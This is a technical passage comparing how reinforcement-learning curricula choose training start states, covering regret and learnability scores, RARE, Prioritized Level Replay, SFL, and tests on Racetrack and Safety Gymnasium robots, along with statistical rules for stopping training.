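There are three common ways to score a start state:

- Weakness is 1 − E, which is the failure rate if E is the goal-reaching probability. EID and EPR use this score.
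- Regret is E* − E, where E* is the value that the best possible policy would achieve from the same state. RARE uses an estimate of it, called the evaluation regret.
- Learnability is E · (1 − E), the success rate times the failure rate. It is 0 for a state that the agent always or never solves, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 for a state that it solves half the time.

Take a trap from which hardly anyone escapes, a difficult bend, and an easy straight:

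| State | Current value | Best attainable | Weakness | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trap | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Bend | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Straight | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Ranking the states by weakness puts the trap first, then the bend, then the straight. Ranking by regret puts the bend first, followed by the straight and the trap, and ranking by learnability swaps the last two. With a floor of 0.2, the trap gets 54% of the practice under weakness and 21% under regret, while the bend's share rises from 34% to 56%.

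The usual argument for learnability is that E is roughly the chance that an episode ends in a success the agent can learn from, and 1 − E is the room left for improvement, so their product roughly estimates the expected gain. This assumes that the best attainable value is 1. In the trap, the room is 0.02 instead of 0.9, which cuts the product from 0.09 to 0.002. Learnability can therefore mislead in the same way as weakness where chance decides many runs, as on Racetrack. A perfect driver in the Narrow Alley shortcut would have nothing left to learn but would still have a learnability of 0.24, almost the maximum.

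Regret doesn't have this defect, but it requires E*. A model checker can compute E* on a small map, as Meerkamp did, but on larger tasks the training algorithm has to estimate it.

### How RARE estimates regret

Gros and colleagues estimate the regret of a state s as

R̂(s) = E_best(s) − E(s),

where E_best(s) is the highest evaluation value that any earlier stage measured in or near this state. "Near" refers to the ordinary straight-line distance between the numbers that describe two states, which on Racetrack include position and velocity. If no earlier stage tested anything nearby, E_best is 1, and the score equals the state's weakness. Every state is new at the first stage, so RARE begins by treating the weakest states as the most important.

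From the second stage on, the estimate compares the agent with its own record. The table shows four states at that point, assuming the first stage tested each of them but none of their neighbours. Negative differences count as 0, and the weight is the estimate plus the floor.

| State | Value at first stage | Value now | Best attainable | True regret | RARE's estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
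| Hopeless | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Solvable but never solved | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Improving | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Forgotten | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The estimate is right about the hopeless state. RARE gives that state high priority for 10,000 episodes and then drops it to the floor, which largely solves the problem of wasted practice. But it does the same to a solvable state that the agent has not learned yet, because every test run fails there too. An archive of 151 states leaves about 66 episodes per state between two stages, and perhaps twice as many for a weak one. If the agent doesn't succeed in those episodes, the state's weight falls to a sixth of its previous value.

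The improving state also drops to the floor. The agent does better there than ever before, so the estimated regret is zero, although it is still 40 points short. An agent that improves everywhere would practice almost evenly across the archive. The estimate does reliably detect lost skill, so it is a good remedy for catastrophic forgetting.

Nearby states can correct some of these errors. If the agent once scored 0.8 right next to a state it has never solved, that state has an estimated regret of 0.8 and gets a lot of practice. Training then concentrates at the edge of the area where the agent already drives well, which is a sensible place to expand. But a neighbour's score can also be misleading. The doomed car from the beginning of this section, at speed four with five free cells, has a neighbour at speed three, which needs only three cells to stop. If the slower car ever scored 0.6, the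 doomed one has an estimated regret of 0.6 at every later stage, which gives it four times the weight of a state at the floor. The balance between these effects depends on how close states must be to count as neighbours, and the paper's list of settings doesn't include this distance.

Sampling error matters less. The highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high, so even a state whose success rate never changes appears to have some regret. For a success rate of 0.59 and nine stages of 738 runs each, this error is about 0.03, which is small compared with the floor.

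Gros and colleagues also rescale the estimates linearly to the range from 0 to 1, but don't say which values become 0 and 1. If those values are −1 and 1, the smallest and largest possible differences, then a regret of zero becomes 0.5. A state with maximum regret would then have only 1.7 times the weight of a state with none, instead of six times.

### An error in the printed formula

RARE's EID variant turns these estimates into start probabilities. For an archived state, the printed formula is

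p(s) = ψ · (R̂(s) + ε_p) / Σ (1 − R̂(s′) + ε_p),

and for an official start state 1 − ψ takes the place of ψ, the weight that balances the archive against the starting line. These probabilities do not add up to 1, because the sum in the denominator contains 1 − R̂ where the numerator has R̂. With the true regrets of the trap, the bend and the straight, the numerators add up to 1.07 and the denominator is 3.13, so even without ψ the three probabilities total only 34%.

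The slip probably comes from the EID formula, in which 1 − E is the weight itself. Gros and colleagues had already printed it in a 2024 workshop version of the paper. The natural reading is

p(s) = w(s) · (R̂(s) + ε_p) / Σ w(s′) · (R̂(s′) + ε_p),

where w is ψ for archived states and 1 − ψ for official ones. Software that draws items in proportion to a list of weights does this division automatically, so the experiments need not have suffered from the error.

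### Training with and without the regret estimate

To test whether the estimate helps, Gros and colleagues designed a map called Maze-extended. Narrow passages connect the bottom cells to the rest of the map, and because accelerations can fail, even the best policy often crashes on the way out. They compared RARE with a version that has the same archive and restarts but scores states by weakness, training each version with several seeds and averaging the results.

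For the EPR variant, the group counted how often each cell appeared in training. Without the regret estimate, the agent learned to get through the alley at the bottom but kept training there long after it had stopped improving. With the estimate, it practised there less, but still often enough. Go-Explore covered the rest of the map almost evenly but never found a way through the alley.

For the EID variant, agents trained with the regret estimate had a clearly higher average return and a higher probability of reaching the goal, although the paper shows this only in a bar chart, without exact numbers.

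The results fit the argument, but they come from a map built to suit it. They are incomplete, since the paper gives no scores for the EPR pair and no training counts for the EID pair. They also do not separate the effect of regret from the effect of even practice. Once most regret estimates are close to zero, RARE spreads its episodes almost evenly over the archive, so picking archived states at random might have worked just as well. Testing a version that uses the exact regret, computed by a model checker, would show how much is lost by estimating it.

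### Earlier curricula based on success rates

Other researchers were choosing training situations by success rate several years before the first evaluation stages. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes how a simulated robot arm learned to put a ring on a peg and to turn a key in a lock, with a reward only for finishing. The method takes short random walks from a finished state to find nearby start states. It trains the robot from these and keeps the ones from which the robot succeeds in 10% to 90% of attempts. The next random walks begin there, so the start states move away from the goal as the robot improves.

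With start states drawn evenly from the whole area, the robot succeeded in about 10% of its attempts at the ring and 2% at the key, almost always from right next to the goal. With the reverse curriculum, it also succeeded from many distant states. Without the 10–90% filter, it learned more slowly but still did better than with even sampling.

Florensa and colleagues took the success rates from the training episodes, because testing the start states separately would have required too many extra runs. With their settings, each of the 300 start states gets fewer than two episodes if every episode runs to the time limit, and perhaps a handful if many end early. With so few episodes, a state passes the filter only if it has at least one success and one failure. After two episodes, the chance of this is 2E(1 − E), twice the learnability, so the filter is a rough form of learnability sampling.

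Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, applied the same band to goals. A simulated four-legged robot had to learn to walk to any point in a maze, and a second network was trained to propose goals of intermediate difficulty. Only about a fifth of the proposed goals were inside the band, but the robot learned nearly as fast as in an idealised version that drew all its goals from the band and needed far more resources. Any lower limit below 25% and any upper limit above 75% gave about the same result.

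This method assumes that some policy can reach every reachable goal reliably, which is reasonable for a robot with little randomness. The assumption fails in Racetrack. Even the best possible policy reaches the goal in only 89% of runs from the hard cells of River, so a typical hard cell would stay in the band permanently. The trap would stay there too, because its success rate can never rise above 12%.

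### Choosing between levels

Later curricula choose between whole levels, which are program-generated versions of a task, such as mazes with different walls. Researchers call this field unsupervised environment design. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) introduced one of its standard methods, which scores each level after the agent plays it and repeats high-scoring levels more often.

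The score is the average size of the errors in the network's value predictions during the last episode. On a level at the edge of the agent's ability, results vary and the errors are large. On a level that the agent always loses, the network correctly predicts failure, so the errors are small and the level drops out, like a never-solved state in RARE. The weights depend only on the order of the scores. In the simplest setting, the highest-scoring level has a weight of 1, the next 1/2, and the next 1/3. Levels that the agent hasn't played for a long time get an extra chance, because their scores are out of date.

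Jiang and colleagues tried this on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with generated levels. They trained agents on 200 levels of each game and tested them on new levels. The method did significantly better than choosing levels evenly in 10 of the 16 games. Combined with a method that alters the game images during training, it raised the test return by 76% over the standard algorithm.

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, replaced the prediction error with estimates of regret because regret comes with a theoretical guarantee. If a teacher picks the levels with the highest regret, the agent trains only on those levels, and neither can do better by changing its own strategy alone, then the agent's largest regret on any level is as small as any policy can make it. If some of the training levels are random, the guarantee weakens by twice their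 share multiplied by the range of possible returns. With returns between 0 and 1 and half of the levels random, the guarantee rules nothing out. Jiang and colleagues therefore used random levels only to compute scores, not to train the network, much as evaluation stages do with their test runs.

One of their estimates, Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), takes the highest return R_max that the agent has ever achieved on a level and subtracts the network's predicted value, averaged over the steps of the episode:

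(1/T) · Σ (R_max − V(s_t))

RARE borrows this idea but replaces the best single run with the best average over 738 runs. This is an important improvement on a noisy task, where one lucky run can make the regret estimate far too high. For example, the car escapes from the trap in one run out of ten, so after 50 episodes there is a 99.5% chance that at least one has succeeded. MaxMC then treats success as attainable and estimates the regret at about 0.9, the same as the weakness score.

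*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis on training methods of this kind, still calls misestimated regret a fundamental challenge and warns that it can put too much weight on tasks that the agent fails by chance. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) mentions one remedy, making the random seed part of the level, which makes the level deterministic. On Racetrack, the level would then fix in advance which accelerations fail. But the best policy for such a level could brake early for a failure that no real driver can foresee, so bad luck would still add to the agent's regret.

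### Do regret estimates measure regret?

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested what these scores measure. In their main task, a simulated robot with a laser sensor drives through 11 by 11 metre rooms full of obstacles. They took the best agent trained with Prioritized Level Replay and MaxMC, collected 2,500 levels spread evenly over ten classes of success rate, and compared each level's scores with the agent's success rate there. MaxMC had no correlation with learnability and rose slightly with the success rate, although true regret should fall as the agent succeeds more often. A second common estimate, based on positive prediction errors, correlated weakly with learnability but varied so much that it also favoured levels the agent had mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the cause is the network's value predictions, which are poor because the robot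 sees only part of the room.

As a result, the agents spent most of their time on levels they could already solve. The table shows averages over training for the levels each method had stored. ACCEL is a variant of Prioritized Level Replay that also makes small random changes to high-scoring levels.

| Method | Average learnability | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritized Level Replay with MaxMC | 0.02 | 84% |
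| ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.01 | 97% |
| Selection by learnability | 0.22 | 59% |

The last row is Rutherford and colleagues' method, Sampling For Learnability (SFL), which effectively has an evaluation stage. After every 50 training updates, it runs the current policy on 5,000 random levels for 2,000 steps each, computes the success rates, and in the robot task keeps the 100 levels with the highest learnability for training. It has no stated error margin. A drive straight across the room takes at least 110 steps, so a level gets about 18 such drives, for which the Okamoto bound gives a margin of 32 percentage points. SFL's good results suggest that choosing training states doesn't require the five-point margin that the Saarbrücken group uses.

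The tests also took much less time, relative to training, than Meerkamp's. On MiniGrid mazes they took 2.2 seconds for every 35 seconds of training, because a graphics processor can simulate up to 25,000 levels at once.

To compare the trained agents, Rutherford and colleagues ran each one ten times on 10,000 random levels that were guaranteed to be solvable. They then reran each agent on the levels where it did worst and reported only the new results, to avoid selection bias. The methods performed similarly on average over all levels, but SFL did clearly better on each agent's worst levels, both in the robot task and on MiniGrid, with ten seeds for each method. When four robots shared a room, the established methods did no better than training on random levels, and SFL outperformed them all.

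Rutherford and colleagues also selected levels by failure rate alone, which is the weakness score. This did as well as SFL when the algorithm drew only solvable levels, but poorly when unsolvable levels were included, because those ranked highest. Practising where the agent fails most thus works well once the unsolvable levels have been removed. In a task without randomness, the best success rate on a solvable level is 1, so weakness and regret are equal on those levels.

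They also tried other scoring curves. On the robot task, a score that peaked at a success rate of 60% did slightly better than one that peaked at 50%, and one that peaked at 99% did badly. A score that gave the same value to all levels with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 did worse than learnability but still beat the established methods. So part of the benefit comes from leaving out levels that the agent always or never solves.

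All of this holds only for deterministic tasks with two outcomes, as Rutherford and colleagues note. In such a task, results on the same level can differ only because the policy picks actions partly at random, and training can remove that variation. On Racetrack, results also differ because the ground is slippery.

### Scores from 2026

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, found a task where learnability fails even without randomness. They added a key and a locked door to MiniGrid mazes. The agent can ignore both in most random mazes, but a few require fetching the key first. SFL did poorly at finding these few and teaching the agent to solve them, and Prioritized Level Replay did extremely poorly whether it used MaxMC or the positive prediction error.

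Mead and colleagues' own score, Maximised Negative Advantage, compares the highest value predicted over the next steps of an episode with what the agent actually ended up with. A large drop suggests that the agent was in a good position and wasted it. With this score, Prioritized Level Replay became the best of the existing methods on the key mazes, over eight training runs. Mead and colleagues think learnability fails there because it uses only the final outcome. Another possible reason is that learnability is low for hard levels. A level that the agent solves 2% of the time scores just 0.02, far less than one it solves half the time.

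The new score's derivation assumes a task without randomness, so on Racetrack a failed braking action would look like a wasted opportunity. Müller's value strategy has the same weakness. Mead and colleagues also set the score of every level that the agent has never solved to zero, because they cannot tell whether it is solvable. RARE's estimate has the same effect from the second stage on. This does less harm if the agent also practises in easier states nearby. Once it solves those, it may start to succeed in the hard state, and practice there teaches it little before then. The reverse curriculum relies on the same process.

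Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, drop regret altogether. They argue that it reflects what an agent could learn in theory and so favours levels that are still beyond its reach. Their method trains the network briefly on a new level, measures how far its parameters θ moved, and then discards the update. The score is

S = ‖θ_new − θ_old‖² / α,

where α is the step size. For one small step in the direction that raises the return fastest, this is approximately the gain in return on that level. On unseen MiniGrid mazes, the middle half of the agents' results averaged 96.4%, compared with 80.8% for the strongest rival, and the method also led on Craftax, a survival game. In a noisy task, however, bad luck in a few runs moves the parameters even if the policy is already as good as it can be, so the trap could still get a high score.

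The evaluation stages already collect the data for another score, the change in a state's evaluation value since the previous stage. Yuan and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Li and others that uses a similar measure, called marginal benefit, and criticise it for being noisy and needing extra test runs. The evaluation stages already include those runs, and with 738 per state, the difference between two estimates has a typical error of less than three percentage points. The trap would fall to the minimum priority after one stage without progress. The bend would keep its practice for as long as the agent went on improving there, whereas it would lose that practice under RARE's estimate. The score still couldn't distinguish a solvable state that the agent has never solved from one that cannot be solved, but a model checker could do so on a map as small as Maze.

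## Does the method work with other learning algorithms and in continuous control?

Nearly all the gains so far come from DQN and its variants on grids. DQN scores every possible action and takes the best one, so it can't control a motor that accepts any value between −1 and 1. Dividing each motor's range into steps works only for very simple machines. With eleven steps per motor, two motors have 121 combinations, and an arm with seven joints has about 19 million. Researchers therefore usually train robots with actor-critic methods, which don't need to score every action.

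### How actor-critic methods learn

An actor-critic method trains two networks. The actor outputs a probability for each action, or a range of likely values for each motor. The critic estimates the expected return from a state. After some runs, the algorithm computes the advantage of each action taken, which is how much better the outcome was than the critic's estimate. It then adjusts the actor so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

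Advantage actor-critic (A2C) does little more than this. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) also limits how far one batch of runs can change the policy. For each step, it maximises

min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − c, 1 + c) · A),

where A is the advantage, r is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and c is usually 0.2. If the car braked with a probability of 0.10 and this turned out well, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.12 and then stays flat.

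A2C and PPO learn only from runs of the current policy and then discard them. EPR therefore has no stored records to prioritise, so only EID can be used. Forgetting is also a greater risk than with DQN. When EID rarely picks a region, DQN's buffer still holds old runs from it, but with A2C or PPO the region almost disappears from the training data at once.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) keeps a replay buffer, so it works with both EID and EPR. It adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, which keeps the agent trying different actions.

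### A2C and PPO on Racetrack

*DSMC Evaluation Stages* also combined A2C with EID, starting runs from every free cell as before. Plain A2C drove perfectly from cells close to the goal line but could not find the goal from most of the map. With EID, it solved a larger area, though the average return rose only slightly. When the score was the goal-reaching probability, EID brought a clear gain on Barto-big and none on River. All the A2C agents remained far behind DQN, and the MiniGrid experiments did not include A2C.

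The group blames the reward, which gives little feedback until the car reaches the goal or crashes. DQN can pass the value of the goal backwards through stored experience, one step at a time, but A2C has to keep reaching the goal with its current policy to learn from it.

EID helps little with this, because it barely changes where training episodes start while the agent still fails almost everywhere. If the agent always succeeds from a fifth of the cells and never from the rest, each unsolved cell gets only 1.2 times its usual number of starts. EID also treats all unsolved cells alike, whether they border the solved area or lie at the far end of the map. The agent can learn most at the border, where the reverse curriculum of Florensa and colleagues would place it.

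Müller tried PPO with the method that restarts from visited states. With the same settings as for DQN, the agents rarely or never reached the goal from the starting line. Müller then tested two learning rates and two strengths of the randomness bonus, raised the lower limit on ψ from 0.2 to 0.4 so that more practice would begin away from the line, and extended training from 100,000 to 400,000 episodes. This took about 45 hours.

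The method helped very little. River-deadend was the only map where any agent reached a goal from the starting line. Plain PPO and three of the four restart agents had learned to drive in a straight line there, with two of those restart agents going right and one going left. The fourth, which used the value strategy, could reach goals in several directions and did better than plain PPO, but still not well. On Maze, several agents kept training in a few small areas, perhaps because staying there avoided a crash. On Hansen-bigger, the best two agents averaged success rates of 24% and 21% over the whole map, but only because they could finish from cells close to the goal.

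Müller explains the straight-line driving as a local optimum. Driving straight earns a decent return, and an agent that starts to learn curves will crash more often at first, so each small change lowers its return. Müller also suspects that PPO needed more episodes, but the evidence for this is weak, because the agents that drove in a straight line had the same success rates after 100,000 episodes as after 400,000.

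### Two simulated robots

Scherer applied RARE to Safety Gymnasium, using the PPO and SAC implementations from the Stable-Baselines3 library. The EID variant ran with both learners, and the EPR variant ran only with SAC. Of the two robots tested, Point has one motor for driving and one for turning, while Car has a motor on each front wheel, which makes it harder to steer.

In the Circle task, the robot earns reward for driving counter-clockwise, fast and close to the edge of a circle with a radius of 1.5 units. Level 1 has walls on the left and right, 1.125 units from the centre, and level 2 adds walls at the top and bottom. The path with the highest reward therefore runs outside the walls, and the robot has to give up some reward to stay safe.

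In the Goal task, the robot drives to a small target, and a new target appears each time it arrives. Level 1 has eight forbidden zones. Level 2 has ten, and ten boxes that the robot must not touch. Safety Gymnasium normally records a cost for such violations and lets the run continue. Scherer ended the run instead, because RARE cannot handle costs. Every official run began at the centre of the map.

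RARE tested its states every 50,000 training steps and always scored them by return. The archive held 25 states. Scherer trained five agents with different seeds for each setting of the Circle task, but only one for each setting of the Goal task. For the final tests, Scherer took the saved version of each agent with the highest training reward. Scherer then used DSMC to estimate its return to within 1 point and its survival probability, the chance of finishing without a violation, to within 0.1.

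### Circle: a gain for the car, less for the point robot

Without walls, all methods performed about equally. With the Car, for instance, PPO earned 20.71 points and RARE with PPO earned 20.45. For the tests with walls, the table compares each learner's average survival probability with and without RARE.

| Robot and level | No penalty for a crash | Penalty of 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Car, level 1 | PPO lower; SAC higher with EID and EPR | PPO lower; SAC lower with EID, higher with EPR |
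| Car, level 2 | PPO higher; SAC higher with EID and EPR | PPO higher; SAC higher with EID, lower with EPR |
| Point, level 1 | PPO higher; SAC higher with EID and EPR | PPO lower; SAC slightly lower with EID and EPR |
| Point, level 2 | PPO lower; SAC lower with EID and EPR | PPO about equal; SAC lower with EID, about equal with EPR |

RARE had the higher survival probability in eight of twelve comparisons without a crash penalty and in three of twelve with a crash penalty. It did better in eight of twelve comparisons with the Car and in three of twelve with the Point robot. Scherer summarises the results more favourably, saying that RARE matched or beat the baselines on this task apart from one outlier. Several of the differences are smaller than the error margin of the tests.

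Scherer also compared how much the five agents trained with each method differed from one another. For PPO with the Car on level 1, the standard deviation of the survival probability was 0.22. RARE reduced it to 0.06, although the average survival probability was slightly lower. The smaller spread would benefit someone who can train only one agent. But a single bad agent can produce such a gap. For example, four agents with a survival probability of 0.95 and one with 0.45 have a standard deviation of 0.22.

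The Point robot on level 2 without a crash penalty is the outlier. Plain SAC survived in almost every run there, with an average of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.01, and both RARE variants did considerably worse. RARE with PPO also did worse than plain PPO. Scherer suspects that one unlucky seed pulled down the average, which could explain one of these three results but is less convincing for all three.

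### Goal: the robot that hardly moves

Scherer also tested a sparse reward on the Goal task, closer to the conditions RARE was designed for. The robot earned 5 points per target and lost 2.5 for a crash, with no reward for merely getting closer. With the Car on level 2, RARE earned far more than plain PPO but survived far less often:

| Robot on level 2 | Learner | Return | Survival probability | Targets per run | Targets per crash |
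|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | PPO | 1.30 | 0.85 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Car | PPO with RARE (EID) | 5.58 | 0.36 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Point | SAC | 5.86 | 0.71 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| Point | SAC with RARE (EID) | 5.85 | 0.70 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| Point | SAC with RARE (EPR) | 5.33 | 0.62 | 1.3 | 3.3 |

The last two columns can be calculated from the others. Plain PPO crashes in 15% of its runs and loses an average of 0.375 points per run as a result. It must therefore earn about 1.68 points per run from targets, or a third of a target.

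Judged by survival alone, plain PPO is much the safer driver. But its training return stayed close to zero throughout, and Scherer concludes that it probably survives by hardly doing anything. A parked robot never drives into a forbidden zone. The last column supports this reading, because both cars reach about 2.2 targets for every crash. RARE's car is not more reckless per target reached; it drives more, and so it collects more targets and more crashes. (The figure for plain PPO is rough, because a margin of 1 point is large for a return of 1.30.)

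Neither car is fit for use. Return alone is no better as a measure, because it would rank RARE's car first without showing that the car crashes in nearly two out of three runs.

Standing still can even be the best policy under some rewards. Scherer also tried 1 point per target with the same crash penalty of 2.5 points. A robot that reaches 2.2 targets per crash loses 0.3 points for every crash under this reward, so it would score higher by parking. All methods had negative average returns on level 2 with this reward, and Scherer warns that their high survival rates were deceptive. At 5 points per target, driving scores higher than parking once the robot reaches more than one target for every two crashes. A robot early in training may not manage even that, which would explain why plain PPO stopped driving.

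The same problem can't arise with the goal-reaching probability on Racetrack, because a run that times out counts as a failure and a parked car therefore scores 0. The Goal task has no final goal, and Scherer used the probability of survival instead, which gives a parked robot a perfect score. Scherer suggests using survival as the score in future evaluation stages, but those stages would find no weak spots in a parked robot. Using the probability of reaching a first target within a fixed time without crashing would avoid this.

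Over-caution is a familiar problem in safe reinforcement learning. Some methods train a safety critic, a network that estimates how dangerous an action is, and keep the agent away from actions with a bad estimate. If the critic overestimates the danger, the agent becomes too cautious. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the amount of caution to how uncertain the critic is, and reports about 40% fewer safety violations with competitive or higher rewards. A drop in violations without a loss of reward is much stronger evidence of safer behaviour than a higher survival rate alone.

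### When RARE helped, and when it didn't

On the Goal task with the sparse reward, RARE helped PPO most where plain PPO had barely learned to act. On level 2, it raised the return but lowered survival with both robots. With the Point robot, the return rose from 4.77 to 6.36. On level 1, where plain PPO could learn the task, RARE was no better and slightly less safe.

SAC left much less room for improvement, perhaps because its bonus for randomness already makes it explore. With the Car on level 2, its return was 4.77 without RARE, 5.38 with the EID variant and 4.87 with the EPR variant, and these differences are within the error margin of 1 point. With the Point robot, SAC alone and the EID variant performed almost the same. On level 1 with the Car, SAC alone did clearly better, earning 64.32 points against 55.97 for the EID variant and 47.12 for the EPR variant, with similar survival rates.

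Gros and colleagues expected RARE to help with dense rewards too, where the agent gets feedback at every step, but did not test this. With Safety Gymnasium's original rewards, which are dense, RARE with PPO had slightly higher return and survival than plain PPO on both hazardous levels of the Goal task. With SAC and the Point robot, RARE did worse than plain SAC, by a wide margin on level 2. When Scherer added a crash penalty to the dense reward, the EID variant with SAC had the highest survival rate on both levels with both robots, but the returns on level 2 were so low that the robots may have been avoiding the task again.

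Scherer's explanation for the mixed results is that a good baseline leaves little to improve. This accounts for ties, but not for the cases where RARE did worse than its baseline. Some of the settings may have contributed to those:

- Scherer lowered the priority floor, which had stabilised training in the 2023 experiments, from 0.2 to 0.01. One state could then get about a hundred times the weight of another, and a state whose estimated regret fell to zero would get almost no practice.
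- For the sparse reward, the scale for evaluation values ended at 25 points, but agents on level 1 earned around 50 or 60. If the stages measured return in the same way as the final tests, and the code capped values at 1, every good state would have looked perfect and RARE could not have told them apart.
- The archive grouped states by position only, as in the original RARE code. In the Goal task, the forbidden zones and the target move from run to run, so two states in the same spot can differ completely. An easy layout could then make a hard one look as if the agent had lost skill there.
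- The printed formula for the EID variant neglects official start states. Here, with equal regret everywhere, it would start only 1% to 14% of episodes at the centre of the map, where all final tests began. But the EPR variant also did worse in several settings, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The tests also needed a lot of simulation. Scherer required at least ten runs per state, so one stage on the Goal task took at least 260 runs of up to 1,000 steps each. If the robots survived every run to the end, testing took at least 260,000 steps for every 50,000 steps of training. As on Racetrack, the baselines got no extra training to make up for this.

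The small number of seeds limits all these comparisons. Detecting a difference of 0.1 in survival probability with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 76 agents per method when the standard deviation between agents is 0.22, as for PPO on the Circle task, and six when it is 0.06. Five seeds are therefore enough to compare the methods only where both train very consistently, and the single seed per setting on the Goal task can't separate the effect of RARE from luck.

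## Can the estimates decide when to stop training?

In the Saarbrücken experiments, the researchers chose the length of training in advance. The pseudocode in Müller's thesis loops for a fixed number of episodes, regardless of the evaluation results. Training continues through the tenth evaluation stage even if the car already drives well from every cell at the fourth, and it stops after the tenth even if the car still crashes in the dead ends.

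Meerkamp then chose the saved policy with the best average in the tests, and Scherer chose the one with the highest training reward. Gros and colleagues conclude in the PyDSMC paper that finding the best agent requires repeated verification during and after training, because the training curve often peaks at a different time from the agent's real performance. Researchers could also use the tests that already run during training to decide when to stop it.

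### A rule for stopping

Suppose the car should reach the goal with a probability of at least 0.8 from every start cell. At each evaluation stage, the computer freezes the network, simulates n runs from each cell, and ends training if every estimate is at least 0.85. The margin of five points protects against lucky estimates. Only an estimate that is too high can cause a false pass, so one side of the Okamoto bound is enough:

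n ≥ ln(1/κ) / (2ε²)

For κ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, this gives 600 runs per cell.

The pass decision on the Maze map needs no further correction for testing 606 cells, although a joint statement about all the estimates would need a union bound over the cells. If one cell's true value is below 0.8, the policy passes only if that cell's estimate exceeds 0.85, which happens in at most 5% of tests. The other 605 results can only turn a pass into a failure.

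However, some good policies fail. If the car's true probability were 0.87 from every cell, it would almost never pass, because a few of its 606 estimates would fall below 0.85 by chance. With a true probability of 0.90, it would pass about 97% of the time.

The threshold must also be attainable. In the shortcut on Narrow Alley, a perfect driver gets out only 59% of the time, so a rule requiring 0.8 everywhere would never end training there. Where a model checker can compute the best attainable value, each region could have its own threshold, such as 90% of that value. The rule also needs a limit on the number of episodes, and if no policy has passed by then, the result to report is that none did.

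### Systems that come close

No published system seems to use such a test to stop training a neural policy. Mazouni and colleagues reviewed 18 papers on testing and verifying neural policies, and under statistical model checking they list only the Saarbrücken group's work on DSMC, the evaluation stages and MoGym.

MoGym is a toolbox from 2022 that trains an agent on a formal model and checks it with DSMC on the same model. The user decides when to check and when to stop. In a demonstration on Racetrack, MoGym's developers tested the policy after every 1,000 episodes. The training return had levelled off, so it could not be used to choose among the policies, but the probability of reaching the goal kept jumping between about 20% and nearly optimal. The best policy reached the goal with a probability of 97.3%, compared with 99.99% for an optimal one.

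The learning loop behind UPPAAL Stratego, a tool that computes schedules and controllers, ends by itself. *On Time with Minimal Expected Cost!* (David, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) describes the loop, which looks for a controller that is guaranteed to meet a deadline at the lowest expected cost. A model checker first removes every move that could break the deadline, and the loop starts by choosing at random among the remaining moves. It then simulates runs, learns from the cheapest ones, and tests the new strategy on 2,000 more runs. After too many attempts without an improvement, it returns to the random strategy in case it was stuck. It stops when it has used up its iterations or resets, and outputs the best strategy it has found.

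This rule limits effort but sets no standard of quality. The model checker enforces the deadline, so it holds in every run. However, the method doesn't establish how far the expected cost is from the optimum, and David and colleagues think that would be very difficult to do.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes a method for improving policies from recorded data that, unlike the UPPAAL loop, includes a test that can reject a policy. The method uses a fifth of the runs recorded under older policies to search for one promising candidate and the rest to test it. Because the candidate has produced no runs itself, the method multiplies each recorded return by the probability that the candidate would have chosen the recorded actions, divided by the probability that the old policy chose them. It then uses these weighted returns to compute a lower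 bound on the candidate's average return. If the bound is above a baseline that the user has set, the algorithm outputs the candidate. Otherwise it outputs "no solution found".

With its error probability set to 5%, the test made few mistakes on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car must climb a hill: fewer than 0.6% of the policies it accepted were worse than the baseline. It made no errors on the other two tasks. The test would need changes to serve as a stopping rule for evaluation stages, because it checks the average return rather than the worst region. The ratio is unnecessary with a simulator, since the candidate policy can drive in it directly.

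Dasagi, Bruce and colleagues (2019), in *Ctrl-Z*, use tests to undo training. After every 30 training episodes, a simulated robot drives 20 test episodes, and the algorithm compares their returns with those of every earlier saved version. The comparison is the share of pairs in which the current version did better:

ρ = (number of pairs with R_current > R_previous) / 20²

If ρ falls below 0.1 for any earlier version, training resumes from the version that beat the current one most clearly. This helped DDPG, a learning algorithm known to be unstable, in five of six tasks, but made no difference to the more stable TD3.

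Two equally good versions have a ρ of about 0.5. With 20 episodes each, chance alone would push it below 0.1 less than once in 50,000 comparisons, so false alarms are very rare. But the algorithm misses moderate losses, because ρ typically falls that low only when the average return has dropped by about 1.8 standard deviations. The formula also fails for goal-reaching tasks. If both versions succeed in 90% of runs, the current one wins a pair only when it succeeds and the other fails, so ρ is about 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.09. The algorithm would then revert although nothing had got worse. Counting a tie as half a win would fix this.

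### Ten chances to pass

Repeating a test during training raises the chance that it wrongly passes a policy at least once. Suppose the policy is just short of the required standard at each of ten stages, and each test independently has a 5% chance of wrongly passing it. The chance that it fails all ten tests is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In the other 40% of cases, training ends with a policy that should have failed.

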